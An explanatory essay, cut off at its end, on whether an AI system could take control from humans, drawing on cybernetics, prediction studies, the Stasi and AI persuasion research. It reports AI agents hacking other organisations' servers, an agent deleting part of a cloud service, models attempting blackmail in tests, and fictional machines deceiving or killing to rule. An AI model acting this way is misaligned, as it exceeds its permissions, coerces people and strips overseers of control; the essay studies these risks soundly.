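# Could a computer that knows enough about people and their systems control what humans control, and what harm would that do?

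## The scenario, and what it means to be in control

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to decide matters that humans now decide. Fiction usually depicts it as a robot uprising, while researchers more often consider less dramatic scenarios. In one version, which needs no robots, a computer system learns more and more about people and about infrastructure, the shared systems that other activities depend on, such as power, water, payments, transport and data networks. It gains control of communications and some of that infrastructure, and eventually decides questions that voters, managers, officials and engineers used to decide.

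The scenario has five parts, and any of them could fail while the others held. The computer would need knowledge of people and the systems they depend on. It would need enough influence over people to get them to do or permit what it requires. It would need access to those systems, by permission or by breaking in. It would have to keep control after people noticed and tried to take it back, and for that it might need a decisive advantage, a lead so large that no rival or coalition could stop its holder from getting its way. The last part is what the computer does with its control, which could cause a great deal of harm or rather little. Much depends on whose goals it serves. If it obeys a few owners whom no one can check, the outcome is a concentration of power in their hands, and the computer is their tool.

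The importance of each link varies between versions of the scenario. A system that people voluntarily give access to has little need to persuade or deceive them, and one that can break in may need to know almost nothing about anyone's psychology.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme, the British mathematician Alan Turing assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He reasoned that such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He took the idea from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants ban machinery for fear of what it may become. Turing did not say what the machines would take control of, or how.

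Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closer to describing a mechanism. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he argued that people can in principle understand and criticise anything a machine does, but may do so too slowly for the criticism to matter. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. A factory owner who programs his plant for maximum output may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

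In the Associated Press report *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, Veiga (2026) writes that Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives. This is a little stronger than Wiener's 1960 article, in which the bottle factory follows its owner's instructions too fast and for too long, rather than pursuing an objective of its own.

Two stories set out the forms that the scenario usually takes. Isaac Asimov set "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) in 2052, when four supercomputers called the Machines manage the world economy. As Deseret News (2026) retells it, they have access to all of humanity's data and have ended famine, waste and unemployment. When small errors appear, the head of the world government investigates and learns from a robot psychologist that they are deliberate. Without giving orders or making threats, the Machines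 are arranging minor setbacks for people who oppose them, to ease those people out of positions of influence. According to the website Asimov Reviews, the story ends with the Machines in charge and providing a better future than humanity could manage alone.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), by contrast, an American president gladly hands the country's nuclear arsenal to a defence computer, which concludes that it can best prevent war by ruling. When its makers secretly try to regain control, it kills enough people to compel obedience, and it gives humanity a choice between peace under its rule and death. Colossus sets terms, meaning that it makes an offer or threat that leaves the other side a choice, however bad, whereas Asimov's Machines act without giving people a choice. In both stories, governments install the computer because the job has become too hard or too frightening for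 people, so it does not have to break in anywhere.

### Setting goals and getting them

Whether the scenario could happen depends partly on what "control" means, and much writing about AI leaves the word undefined. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or any one of several such states. The outcome must also be open. Someone who wants the sun to rise reliably gets what they want, but they don't control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. Winning a fair lottery isn't control either, because it depends on luck, and nobody can be in control of a goal like travelling faster than light, because it isn't plausibly attainable.

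The "someone" can be a person, a company, a government or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. It can also be an AI system if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. Chin and colleagues treat wanting as a matter of function and don't require consciousness. Whoever sets the goal also needs a means of reaching it, which may be a heater with a thermostat or, for the Apollo programme, up to 400,000 workers.

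The ability to set goals must include the ability to change them. For example, a tourist delayed by traffic on the way to the airport can give up the planned flight and book a later one, rather than risk losing the whole holiday by refusing to change the plan. A deadlocked parliament still exists and may command a large and competent civil service, but it cannot set a goal for that service on the question that divides it.

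Control also requires a working control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening to pursue a goal. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heater on or off, and measures again. Each stage can fail on its own. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals temporarily blocked the airspeed sensors, and the unreliable readings eventually led to a complete loss of control of the aircraft. Wiener had compared this kind of failure to ataxia, a condition in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they can no longer sense the position of their bodies. People who could switch a machine off but do not know that they should have much the same problem.

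The loop needs a wide enough variety of responses to handle whatever disturbances occur. Cyberneticians call this condition requisite variety and state it as a theorem. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard, and a missile defence that can stop any one missile may fail against a thousand at once. Chin and colleagues separate what a system *can* do from what it *will* do, and only what it will do counts as control. A heater that its owner has capped to save fuel will let the room freeze even if it is powerful enough to keep the room warm. The distinction matters for the scenario because humans might keep all the switches they now have and still lose control by ceasing to use them.

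Lastly, anyone who acts through other people or machines needs them to have roughly the same goals to stay in control. A delivery company controls its trucks through drivers whose goals at work fit its own. If a driver takes a loaded truck over the state line and sells the goods, the driver is fully in control instead of the company, even though nothing has broken down. An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. This often happens because the system has learned to pursue a stand-in for the intended goal, as when Air Canada's chatbot, presumably built to be helpful, promised a passenger a discount that company policy did not allow.

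Variety and alignment tend to work against each other. Drivers whose company scripts their every move can't adapt when a road closes, but letting them decide for themselves gives them more ways to go wrong. Wiener described the same difficulty in slavery, where a slaveholder wants a slave who is intelligent enough to be useful and also wholly obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". People face a version of this problem when they give an AI system wide discretion because narrow instructions would make it useless.

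Control also comes in degrees, and it is always someone's control of something. Chin and colleagues express the second point with a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), which is "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system good enough to achieve it reliably. A person is in control of a particular goal *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" for some available system *s*. A person can be in control of a goal but not of its parts. For example, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock to the next field without being able to direct any single sheep. A person is in control without qualification if they choose only pairs of goals and systems for which the function is "yes".

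One weakness of that last standard is that a person can meet it by wanting very little. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots with orders to protect people from harm stop them from doing almost anything, and use medicine to make them happy about it. People treated this way presumably set attainable goals and reach them, so they would meet the standard. Chin and colleagues offer a partial answer, because they take being in control to imply freedom in setting goals as well as success in reaching them. But then a judgement about control has to consider goals that a person *could* have set and reached, including ones that nobody is currently trying to reach. This matters in a scenario where a computer may shape what people want, because surveys of satisfied users could not settle whether they had kept control.

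### Influence and power

In ordinary speech, "control" overlaps in meaning with "influence" and "power", and how plausible the scenario looks depends on which of them a writer has in mind. Influence is making a difference to what someone or something does, whether or not the difference is intended. A false rumour or a software fault can influence a share price. Power *over* a person is the ability to get them to do what they would otherwise not do, while power *to* do something is the ability to bring it about. Control, as Chin and colleagues define it, is closest to power *to* do something, but it also requires that the holder chooses the aim and that success does not depend on luck.

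Power over things or people often helps someone control what happens, but it's possible to have power without control. In one of Chin and colleagues' examples, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will stay hungry. Wiener supposed that many a clever Greek slave in Rome must have dominated the actions of a duller master. If he was right, those slaves got their way even though their masters had every legal power over them, including power of life and death. Owning an AI system, or its off switch, gives someone the same kind of power the masters had, which does not settle who decides what happens.

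Evidence for influence is weak evidence for control. Suppose a chatbot shifts its users' opinions by a few points in an experiment. That shows influence, but to show control, the experimenters would have to show that someone could pick an opinion in advance, bring people to it reliably, and bring them back to it after the news or a rival campaign had pushed them away.

### A grid, an election and a market

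The definition is easy to apply to a power grid. The operators in a control room have a goal that engineers can write down as a number, which is to keep the frequency of the alternating current close to 50 or 60 hertz, depending on the country. The frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply, and rises when they draw less. Operators watch it, decide which power stations should produce more or less, give the orders and watch again. Reserve plants give them the variety of response they need. The stations may belong to other companies, so contracts and penalties have to align those companies with the operators' goal. The grid therefore shows all four requirements. But the operators do not decide how much electricity people want, what it costs, or whether a town accepts a new power line, and someone who took over the control room would not gain control of those things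 either.

A national election is a harder case, because who is in control depends on the goal. If the goal is for a particular candidate to win, no voter controls the outcome, since a single vote almost never decides it. A party can campaign for the candidate but cannot reliably bring about a win, and if it could, most people would say that the country no longer held real elections. So in a fair and close election, nobody controls who wins.

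Voters together do have some control over a different goal, that the government should broadly do what the public wants or else lose office. Chin and colleagues describe voting as a way for the people to impose alignment on the government by narrowing what it can do and still stay in power. This control is slow, because opinion changes every day and elections come every few years. Those in office can also narrow what the people can do, by restricting speech. "Controlling an election" might therefore mean fixing one result or disabling the voters' means of correcting the government, and a computer could do the second without favoring any candidate.

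In a market that nobody runs, traders control their own orders, but no one controls the price. This can produce outcomes that every participant would have refused. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose automatic pricing systems reacted to each other until one book's price passed $23 million, at which neither seller could hope to sell it. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms, none of which needed to be AI, entered a rapid feedback loop and briefly crashed the stock market.

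The market is also a hard case for the definition. Chin and colleagues allow that a group may have a goal nobody ever stated, if observers can infer one from its behaviour. Mathematics, as a field, has the goal of discovering mathematical truths. By that reasoning, a market might have the goal of matching supply with demand, and because prices tend to recover after a shortage, one could say the market is in control. If observers can infer goals this freely, almost anything that settles into a pattern is in control of that pattern. The requirement about goals can avoid this result, because the market cannot reset the goal that observers attribute to it. A government can impose a price cap or close the exchange for a day, but then the government has set the goal, and the question becomes how reliably the government can achieve it.

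These cases make "what humans control" an awkward phrase. Particular people control particular things, many important outcomes have no controller, and humanity as a whole has, as Chin and colleagues put it, "no defined locus of authority". Nor does it have agreed objectives or a control loop that anyone designed. A computer could therefore come to control what humans control in two different ways. It could displace the people who now hold particular controls, such as the grid operators, or it could acquire control where there had been none, for instance by fixing prices across an economy that no ministry had ever managed to plan. Asimov's Machines mostly do the latter. No emperor or parliament has ever controlled everything, so the total version of the scenario would require the machine to do much more than take over from people.

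### AI agents in late 2026, and loss without a winner

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions as well as answering questions. By late 2026 agents write and alter software, issue commands directly to other computers, and have carried out a large part of the work in at least one sophisticated espionage operation. AI more broadly helps to approve credit, moderate online content, trade shares and move goods in warehouses. An assistant that the payments company Klarna introduced in 2024 handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, though Klarna later admitted that it had cut too many staff and began hiring again. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Agents have also exceeded their instructions. Veiga reports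 that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, and that days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, although observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published before the summer's incidents, had found early signs of the abilities that could enable a loss of control, but not at a level high enough to do so.

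In most writing on AI, "loss of control" means that humans can no longer prevent, limit or reverse important things that AI systems do. Chin and colleagues ask instead what people can no longer achieve. Either loss can happen without the other. People might be unable to direct an AI system and still get everything they care about, at least for a time. They might also keep every AI system under close control and find that they can no longer do things they used to manage.

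Judges, journal editors and cloud customers have already lost some control in small ways, without any machine gaining it. Generative AI has made fake evidence easy to produce, but checking it is still laborious, so courts face more of it than their procedures can easily handle. Scientific journals and archives have the same trouble with mass-produced papers. Chin and colleagues report that in December 2025 an AI agent deleted and rebuilt part of Amazon's cloud computing service, causing a regional outage of more than 13 hours that stopped customers' systems as well as Amazon's own.

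The total amount of control is not fixed. Sometimes one party gains what another loses, as when a government uses AI to watch and silence its opponents. But better tools can give everyone more control, and where thousands of firms depend on three suppliers, one failure can take control from many of them at once. A system that wrecked the payment networks but could not run them would deprive millions of people of control over their own affairs and gain little itself. It would also need to know much less about those networks than a system trying to operate them.

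## How much control knowledge of people and systems can give

Wrecking a payment network takes less knowledge than running one, and the mathematics of control explains why. In cybernetics, control means narrowing down what can happen. A system left alone could end up in any of many states, and its controller has to get it into one of a few target states. How well the controller can do this depends on how many different responses it has and how much it knows when it chooses among them.

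### Requisite variety

In the 1950s the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby turned the condition of requisite variety into a formula. Variety is the number of different states something can be in. On the usual scale it comes in bits, so that each doubling of the number adds one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the formula as

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*

where *D* stands for the disturbances that may hit the system, *R* for the regulator's responses and *E* for the outcomes that matter. *K* is buffering, the variety that the system absorbs without any help, as thick walls even out the temperature of a house. Suppose that sixteen disturbances are possible (4 bits), that the regulator has four responses (2 bits) and that there is no buffering. Then at least four different outcomes (2 bits) remain possible, however cleverly the regulator chooses. If it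 answers two different disturbances in the same way, it gets two different results.

Principia Cybernetica Web rejects the version of the law that people often quote, which leaves out *K* and requires a controller to have at least as much variety as whatever it controls. Its example is a bacterium, which can only speed up or slow down its random movements but still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. So even if billions of people have more variety than any computer, that alone doesn't rule out a computer controlling them. Much of social life regulates itself, and a ruler of any kind can leave it alone, at least if the ruler is content with where it settles.

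### Whether a controller needs a model

A controller with plenty of responses can still pick the wrong one. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, linked his law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much noise a correction channel can remove. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, went further and argued that regulating a system requires modelling it. If that were true without qualification, a computer would need a model of a society to control it, and people could protect themselves by withholding the data needed to build one.

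Conant and Ashby measure a regulator's success by entropy, which is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to identify an outcome. The best regulator makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. If a regulator responds to the same state of the system in different ways, with different results, it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response whose result is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each state. If several responses lead to that outcome, the regulator can always use the same one without raising the entropy. It then follows a rule that assigns one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

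That is a very loose definition of "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that just copied its input would qualify, and that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state perfectly. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition covers systems that use no internal model. Conant and Ashby themselves accepted that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered those needlessly complicated. Low entropy is also a poor measure of success. In the discussion of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that does nothing there gets a perfectly predictable result, so it counts as good. Another reader replied that "good" here only means good at keeping things regular. That reading fits the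 mathematics, but it loses most of what made the slogan interesting.

Later work has repaired the theorem and shows when a controller needs a model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, though those beliefs may be trivial. Wentworth finds that a controller must store a real model if it has to act optimally, receives information in stages, can keep only a little of that information, and learns only later which of many tasks it faces. These conditions fit a government, which has many tasks and must remember some of what it learns, better than a thermostat, which has one task and needs no memory.

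The result that bears most directly on AI agents concerns how far ahead they can work. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of as many as *n* successive steps, and that succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent would. Anyone who can watch what it chooses can then work out, for each action, the probability *p* that the action moves the world from one given state to another. The error in that estimate is at most

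√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For example, suppose an agent does half as well as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps. If an action has an even chance of working, one can always estimate that chance from the agent's behaviour to within ten percentage points. So even a fairly unreliable agent must have learned a good deal about its environment to handle long tasks. An agent that only looks one step ahead need not have learned any of this. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. But Richens and colleagues assume an environment whose probabilities never change, which is a strong assumption about human beings. They also infer knowledge from competence, and the reverse inference doesn't hold, because an agent with an excellent model may have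 no means of acting on it.

### What each bit buys

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a number on the value of knowledge. They compare a controller that acts blindly with one that first measures the system, and they prove that

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*

Here Δ*H*(closed) is the entropy, or uncertainty, that a controller can remove if it measures the system, Δ*H*(open) is the most it can remove without measuring, and *I* is the number of bits it learns about the system by measuring. Each bit learned therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what it could remove without measuring.

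Suppose someone wants to set a dial to 0 but can't see it. The dial has eight equally likely positions, numbered 0 to 7, so the uncertainty is 3 bits (2³ = 8). If they can only turn the dial by some number of places, turning it blindly doesn't help, because all eight positions remain equally likely. Telling them whether the dial is in the lower half (0 to 3) or the upper half (4 to 7) gives them one bit. If it is in the upper half, they turn it back four places. Either way, the dial is now somewhere from 0 to 3, and 2 bits of uncertainty remain. A second bit lets them narrow this to two positions, and a third lets them set the dial to 0.

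Suppose next that the dial also has a lever that moves it from any odd position to the even position just below. Pulling the lever without knowing anything about the dial's position leaves only 0, 2, 4 and 6 as possible positions, which removes one bit of uncertainty. Finally, suppose the dial has a spring that returns it to 0 from any position. The table gives the uncertainty that remains in each case.

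| Bits learned | Turning only | Turning and lever | Spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The words "at most" are needed because a bit can be useless. If the dial turns only four places at a time, knowing whether the number is odd doesn't help. Touchette and Lloyd note that removing uncertainty is only a precondition for control. A spring that always returned the dial to 5 would remove all uncertainty about the number but never reach the goal.

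Switching something off works like the spring. A power grid can run in an enormous number of states, with different stations, loads and flows, and opening enough circuit breakers blacks it out from any of them. A saboteur doesn't need to know which state the grid was in, while its operators have to keep learning about it as demand changes. The saboteur does need to know where the breakers are, how to reach them and how to stop engineers from closing them again, but that is little compared with what the operators use in a day. A computer that threatened people with blackouts would therefore need far less knowledge than one that tried to govern them.

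The same asymmetry helps people who want to stop a computer. They can turn it off without understanding what it is doing or predicting its next move, as long as the off switch still works and they know when to press it.

### How predictable people are

The Fragile Families Challenge is the best-known test of how well a person's past predicts their future. Sociologists had been following families in large American cities since the birth of a child around 2000. They interviewed parents, teachers and eventually the children, and visited their homes. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*) gave 160 research teams up to 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, from birth to age 9. The teams also received outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. They had to predict six of those outcomes for families whose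 results they couldn't see: the child's school grades and perseverance, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken job training.

The score was *R*², which is 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached about 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades, according to the review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), and at most 0.06 for the other four outcomes. With an *R*² of 0.2, the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than if you guessed the average for every family. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winners. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the truth, so the poor accuracy was apparently not due to a lack of clever methods.

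*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the six outcomes were an unlucky choice by trying to predict 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median *R*² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes were those that change slowly, such as height, household income (*R*² of 0.53) and whether a child's parents were married to each other (0.63). For the median outcome, the chosen model improved on the *R*² of a one-variable model by 0.01.

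A few thousand families may be too few. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) trained a model called life2vec on Denmark's records of the health, work, income and addresses of its roughly six million inhabitants. The model is the kind of neural network that underlies language models, and its input is each life written as a sequence of events, much like sentences in a text. It predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is 11 per cent better than the best earlier methods, a real improvement but still far from reliably predicting who will die.

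In a Dutch contest to predict births, models using a survey of 1,382 people did at least as well as models using government registers that cover the whole population. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers used one source or the other to predict who would have a child within three years. Models were scored on F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the people who will have a child and rarely names anyone who won't. The best model using the registers scored 0.59, and a version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model each scored 0.57. The best survey model scored 0.76. Part of the gap arose because births were more common in the survey sample, but the survey still did no worse when the organisers adjusted for this. Its advantage came largely from asking whether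 people intended to have a child, which the registers don't record. Predictions based on that answer alone scored 0.64.

In the Dutch study, adding register records beyond the first 100,000 or so people hardly improved the predictions. Chance also limits accuracy. Sivak and colleagues simulated the randomness of conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure, and estimated that even a perfect model would score between 0.86 and 0.96. Better data may close much of the gap to that limit, and a system with access to people's private messages would have more information about their intentions than any register contains.

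Language models can also simulate particular people. Researchers give the model a person's answers to one set of questions and ask it to answer others as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a project that did this for 2,058 Americans. The simulated answers were right about 72 per cent of the time, which is 88 per cent as accurate as the people were at reproducing their own answers later. A model can score highly without knowing an individual well, by giving the answers that most people give. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested for this with personality questionnaires and found that in many configurations the simulated people stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 was best at capturing individuals, but only for some traits.

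Knowing how people behave on average can be enough to influence a large group. A company that sets prices, or a party that wants two per cent more of the vote, doesn't need to know what any one person will do. Averages are less useful to a ruler who fears one determined opponent. Combining data can also make prediction easier. Cantrell and colleagues found a small effect of this kind even within single families, where measures that combined several answers had a median *R*² of 0.06, against 0.02 for single answers.

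AI systems have also been catching up with the best human forecasters of public events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test, ForecastBench, with questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. A perfect score is 0, and always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters, people with a long record of unusual accuracy, scored 0.081 and the best language model 0.101. It projected that the models would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026. Even a system that beats every human forecaster may not be able to predict very far ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, had earlier found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead.

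### Scattered knowledge and people who react

The economist Friedrich Hayek doubted that anyone could collect the necessary knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which he wrote against central planning, he argued that the facts an economy runs on are scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which customer will wait. Prices let people act on facts they have never learned. When a source of tin fails, for example, the price rises and people use less tin without knowing why. Hayek later described competition as a discovery procedure, because some facts, such as what customers will pay for a new product, come to light only when people try things.

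Phones, payment records and sensors now capture much of the information that Hayek's planners would have had to ask for, which weakens the first half of his argument. More data doesn't weaken the second half, because there are no records of things nobody has tried. But a computer can also try things. An online shop that shows different prices to different visitors is using Hayek's discovery procedure for its own benefit. This depends on the visitors being free to leave, and a ruler who decides what everyone buys soon stops finding out what they would have bought. Hayek was also writing about running an entire economy, and someone who only wants to cut off the supply of tin needs to know much less, such as where the tin is.

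People are also hard to predict because they react to predictions about themselves. Drivers who hear that a road will be jammed take a different one, and the road stays clear. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can still be correct if it allows for people's reactions. Suppose that the share of a town that attends a festival is 90 per cent minus half the share the organisers forecast. If they forecast 90 per cent, only 45 per cent will come, but if they forecast 60 per cent, 60 per cent will come. A correct forecast exists whenever people's reactions change smoothly with the number they hear, but not when one person hears a yes-or-no prediction and does the opposite. A computer could keep its predictions secret, but it would have to act on them, and if the police always arrive before the strikers do, the strikers will work out what the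 computer expects.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue more broadly that no computer can master society. They hold that minds and societies are complex systems that keep producing new kinds of behaviour, never settle into a fixed set of possible states, and depend on context. A computer can only run mathematical models, and they argue that nobody can write equations that predict such a system well enough, because its past data is not a representative sample of its future.

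The studies of births and family life fit what Landgrebe and Smith say about prediction. Their conclusion about ruling also depends on the premise that controlling a system requires predicting it accurately. Human rulers have never had a mathematical model of society, yet some have controlled much of it. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that human rulers understand other people in a way no program could, but settling whether AI systems can learn to do so requires evidence about those systems.

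### Steering without a long forecast

A controller that can keep checking and correcting a system often doesn't need to predict far ahead. Touchette and Lloyd show this for chaotic systems, in which tiny errors grow until any forecast is worthless. If the uncertainty about such a system doubles at every step, an error of one part in a million grows to cover the system's whole range in about twenty steps. To hold the same system near a chosen point, a controller has to learn at least one bit about it per step. It can do this by measuring the system at each step, and then correct it with a small push, without ever predicting where it would be twenty steps later. This is the main reply to Landgrebe and Smith, and it also explains how grid operators manage without knowing how much electricity each person will use tomorrow.

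A controller that relies only on feedback must let some errors happen before it can correct them. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow. If its blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but normally the skin senses the cold air and the cow starts to warm itself before its blood cools. Relying only on feedback is fine when errors are small, visible and easy to reverse, as they mostly are with the frequency of a power grid. It is much riskier for a ruler facing a bank run or an uprising, which may have succeeded before the second measurement.

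### The Stasi in 1989

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, is about the closest historical test of whether knowing people is enough to control them. By 1989 it had around 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people. It held files on millions, opened letters and tapped telephones. Its spying did lasting harm to the people it watched. It also helped keep a government without free elections in power for almost forty years, so its knowledge evidently gave the state some control.

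The Stasi knew the organised opposition well. In June 1989 it reported that about 2,500 people were active in opposition groups. On 31 August its head, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether another workers' uprising like that of 17 June 1953 was about to break out. A colonel from Gera assured him that it would not, since they were there to prevent it. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in protest.

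Most of those marchers had not belonged to any group. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran argued that people under such governments hide what they think, and that each has a private threshold, the number of people who must already be protesting before they will join. A few more people on the street can then bring out thousands, and the Stasi could not have predicted this from its files. The marchers themselves might have said in August that they would stay at home. This is a harsher form of Hayek's problem, because the Stasi's surveillance gave people a reason to hide what the Stasi most needed to know.

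The government's responses failed as well. Hungary had opened its border with Austria in September, and thousands of East Germans were leaving through it. The Stasi could count them but couldn't stop them. Soviet tanks had put down the 1953 uprising, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept Soviet troops in their barracks. In Leipzig the security forces had thousands of men ready, but the local leadership got no clear order from Berlin and let the march pass. On 9 November a Politburo member, Günter Schabowski, mistakenly announced that new travel rules applied at once. Crowds went to the Berlin Wall, where a Stasi officer gave the order to open the first gate without permission from his superiors.

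A computer could have read every report on the day it arrived and might have noticed sooner that people were losing their fear. But it couldn't have closed Hungary's border or made the Soviets send out their tanks. For most of its history, the East German government had ruled with less information in its files than it had in 1989, but its opponents had expected the Soviets to use those tanks.

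## Control over people through what they read and hear

The East German state ran the country's newspapers and broadcasters and decided what citizens could print, but it had much less influence over what they believed. Most of them could watch West German television at home. A computer that talked privately with millions of people every day might influence their beliefs more than the state did. Whether it would control them depends on how it changed what they thought and how reliably it could produce a particular result.

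### Four ways to move people

A town that wants fewer cars in its centre can inform people by publishing travel times by car and by bus. It can persuade them by arguing that buses make the air cleaner. It can deceive them by announcing that the car parks are full when they are half empty. Or it can shape what they want, perhaps by teaching children that driving into town is embarrassing, so that in twenty years nobody needs persuading. Threats also use words, as when AI models tried blackmail in tests, but they work by making the consequences of refusing worse.

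*Power: A Radical View* (1974), by the sociologist Steven Lukes, describes three dimensions of power. The first is winning an open dispute, and the second is keeping an issue from coming up for decision. The third is shaping what people want, so that they want or accept whatever suits the powerful and no dispute arises. It is hard to know what people would have wanted without this influence, since parents and teachers shape wants too. One rough test is whether people would still endorse the change in their wants if they knew how and why it came about.

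Each of the four can amount to control, but doesn't always. A navigation service can steer a city's traffic with true information because it can rely on drivers wanting the quickest road, monitor the traffic and change its advice. A lie told to a stranger may achieve nothing, and if it works but the liar couldn't count on the result, it is influence rather than control. Deceiving people or shaping their wants can also take control away from them without giving the speaker much. Deceived people are trying to control things using false information, and people whose wants someone else has shaped no longer fully set their own goals.

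### What one conversation does

Most of the evidence concerns political persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model instructed to persuade them. After conversations averaging nine minutes, ratings moved about 9 points further towards the model's position than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

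Views of well-known politicians are harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Afterwards, the two groups' preferences between the candidates differed by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118) produced differences of 10.0 and 9.9 points. Because the chatbots in each experiment argued for opposing sides, either one alone presumably had about half the effect. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political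 advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

AI systems now also persuade better than expert humans, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When the researchers gave people a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a canvasser. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also finds sizeable effects on political behaviour. But opinions and actions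 don't always change together, so a change in people's survey answers is an uncertain guide to what they will do.

### Personal details and better arguments

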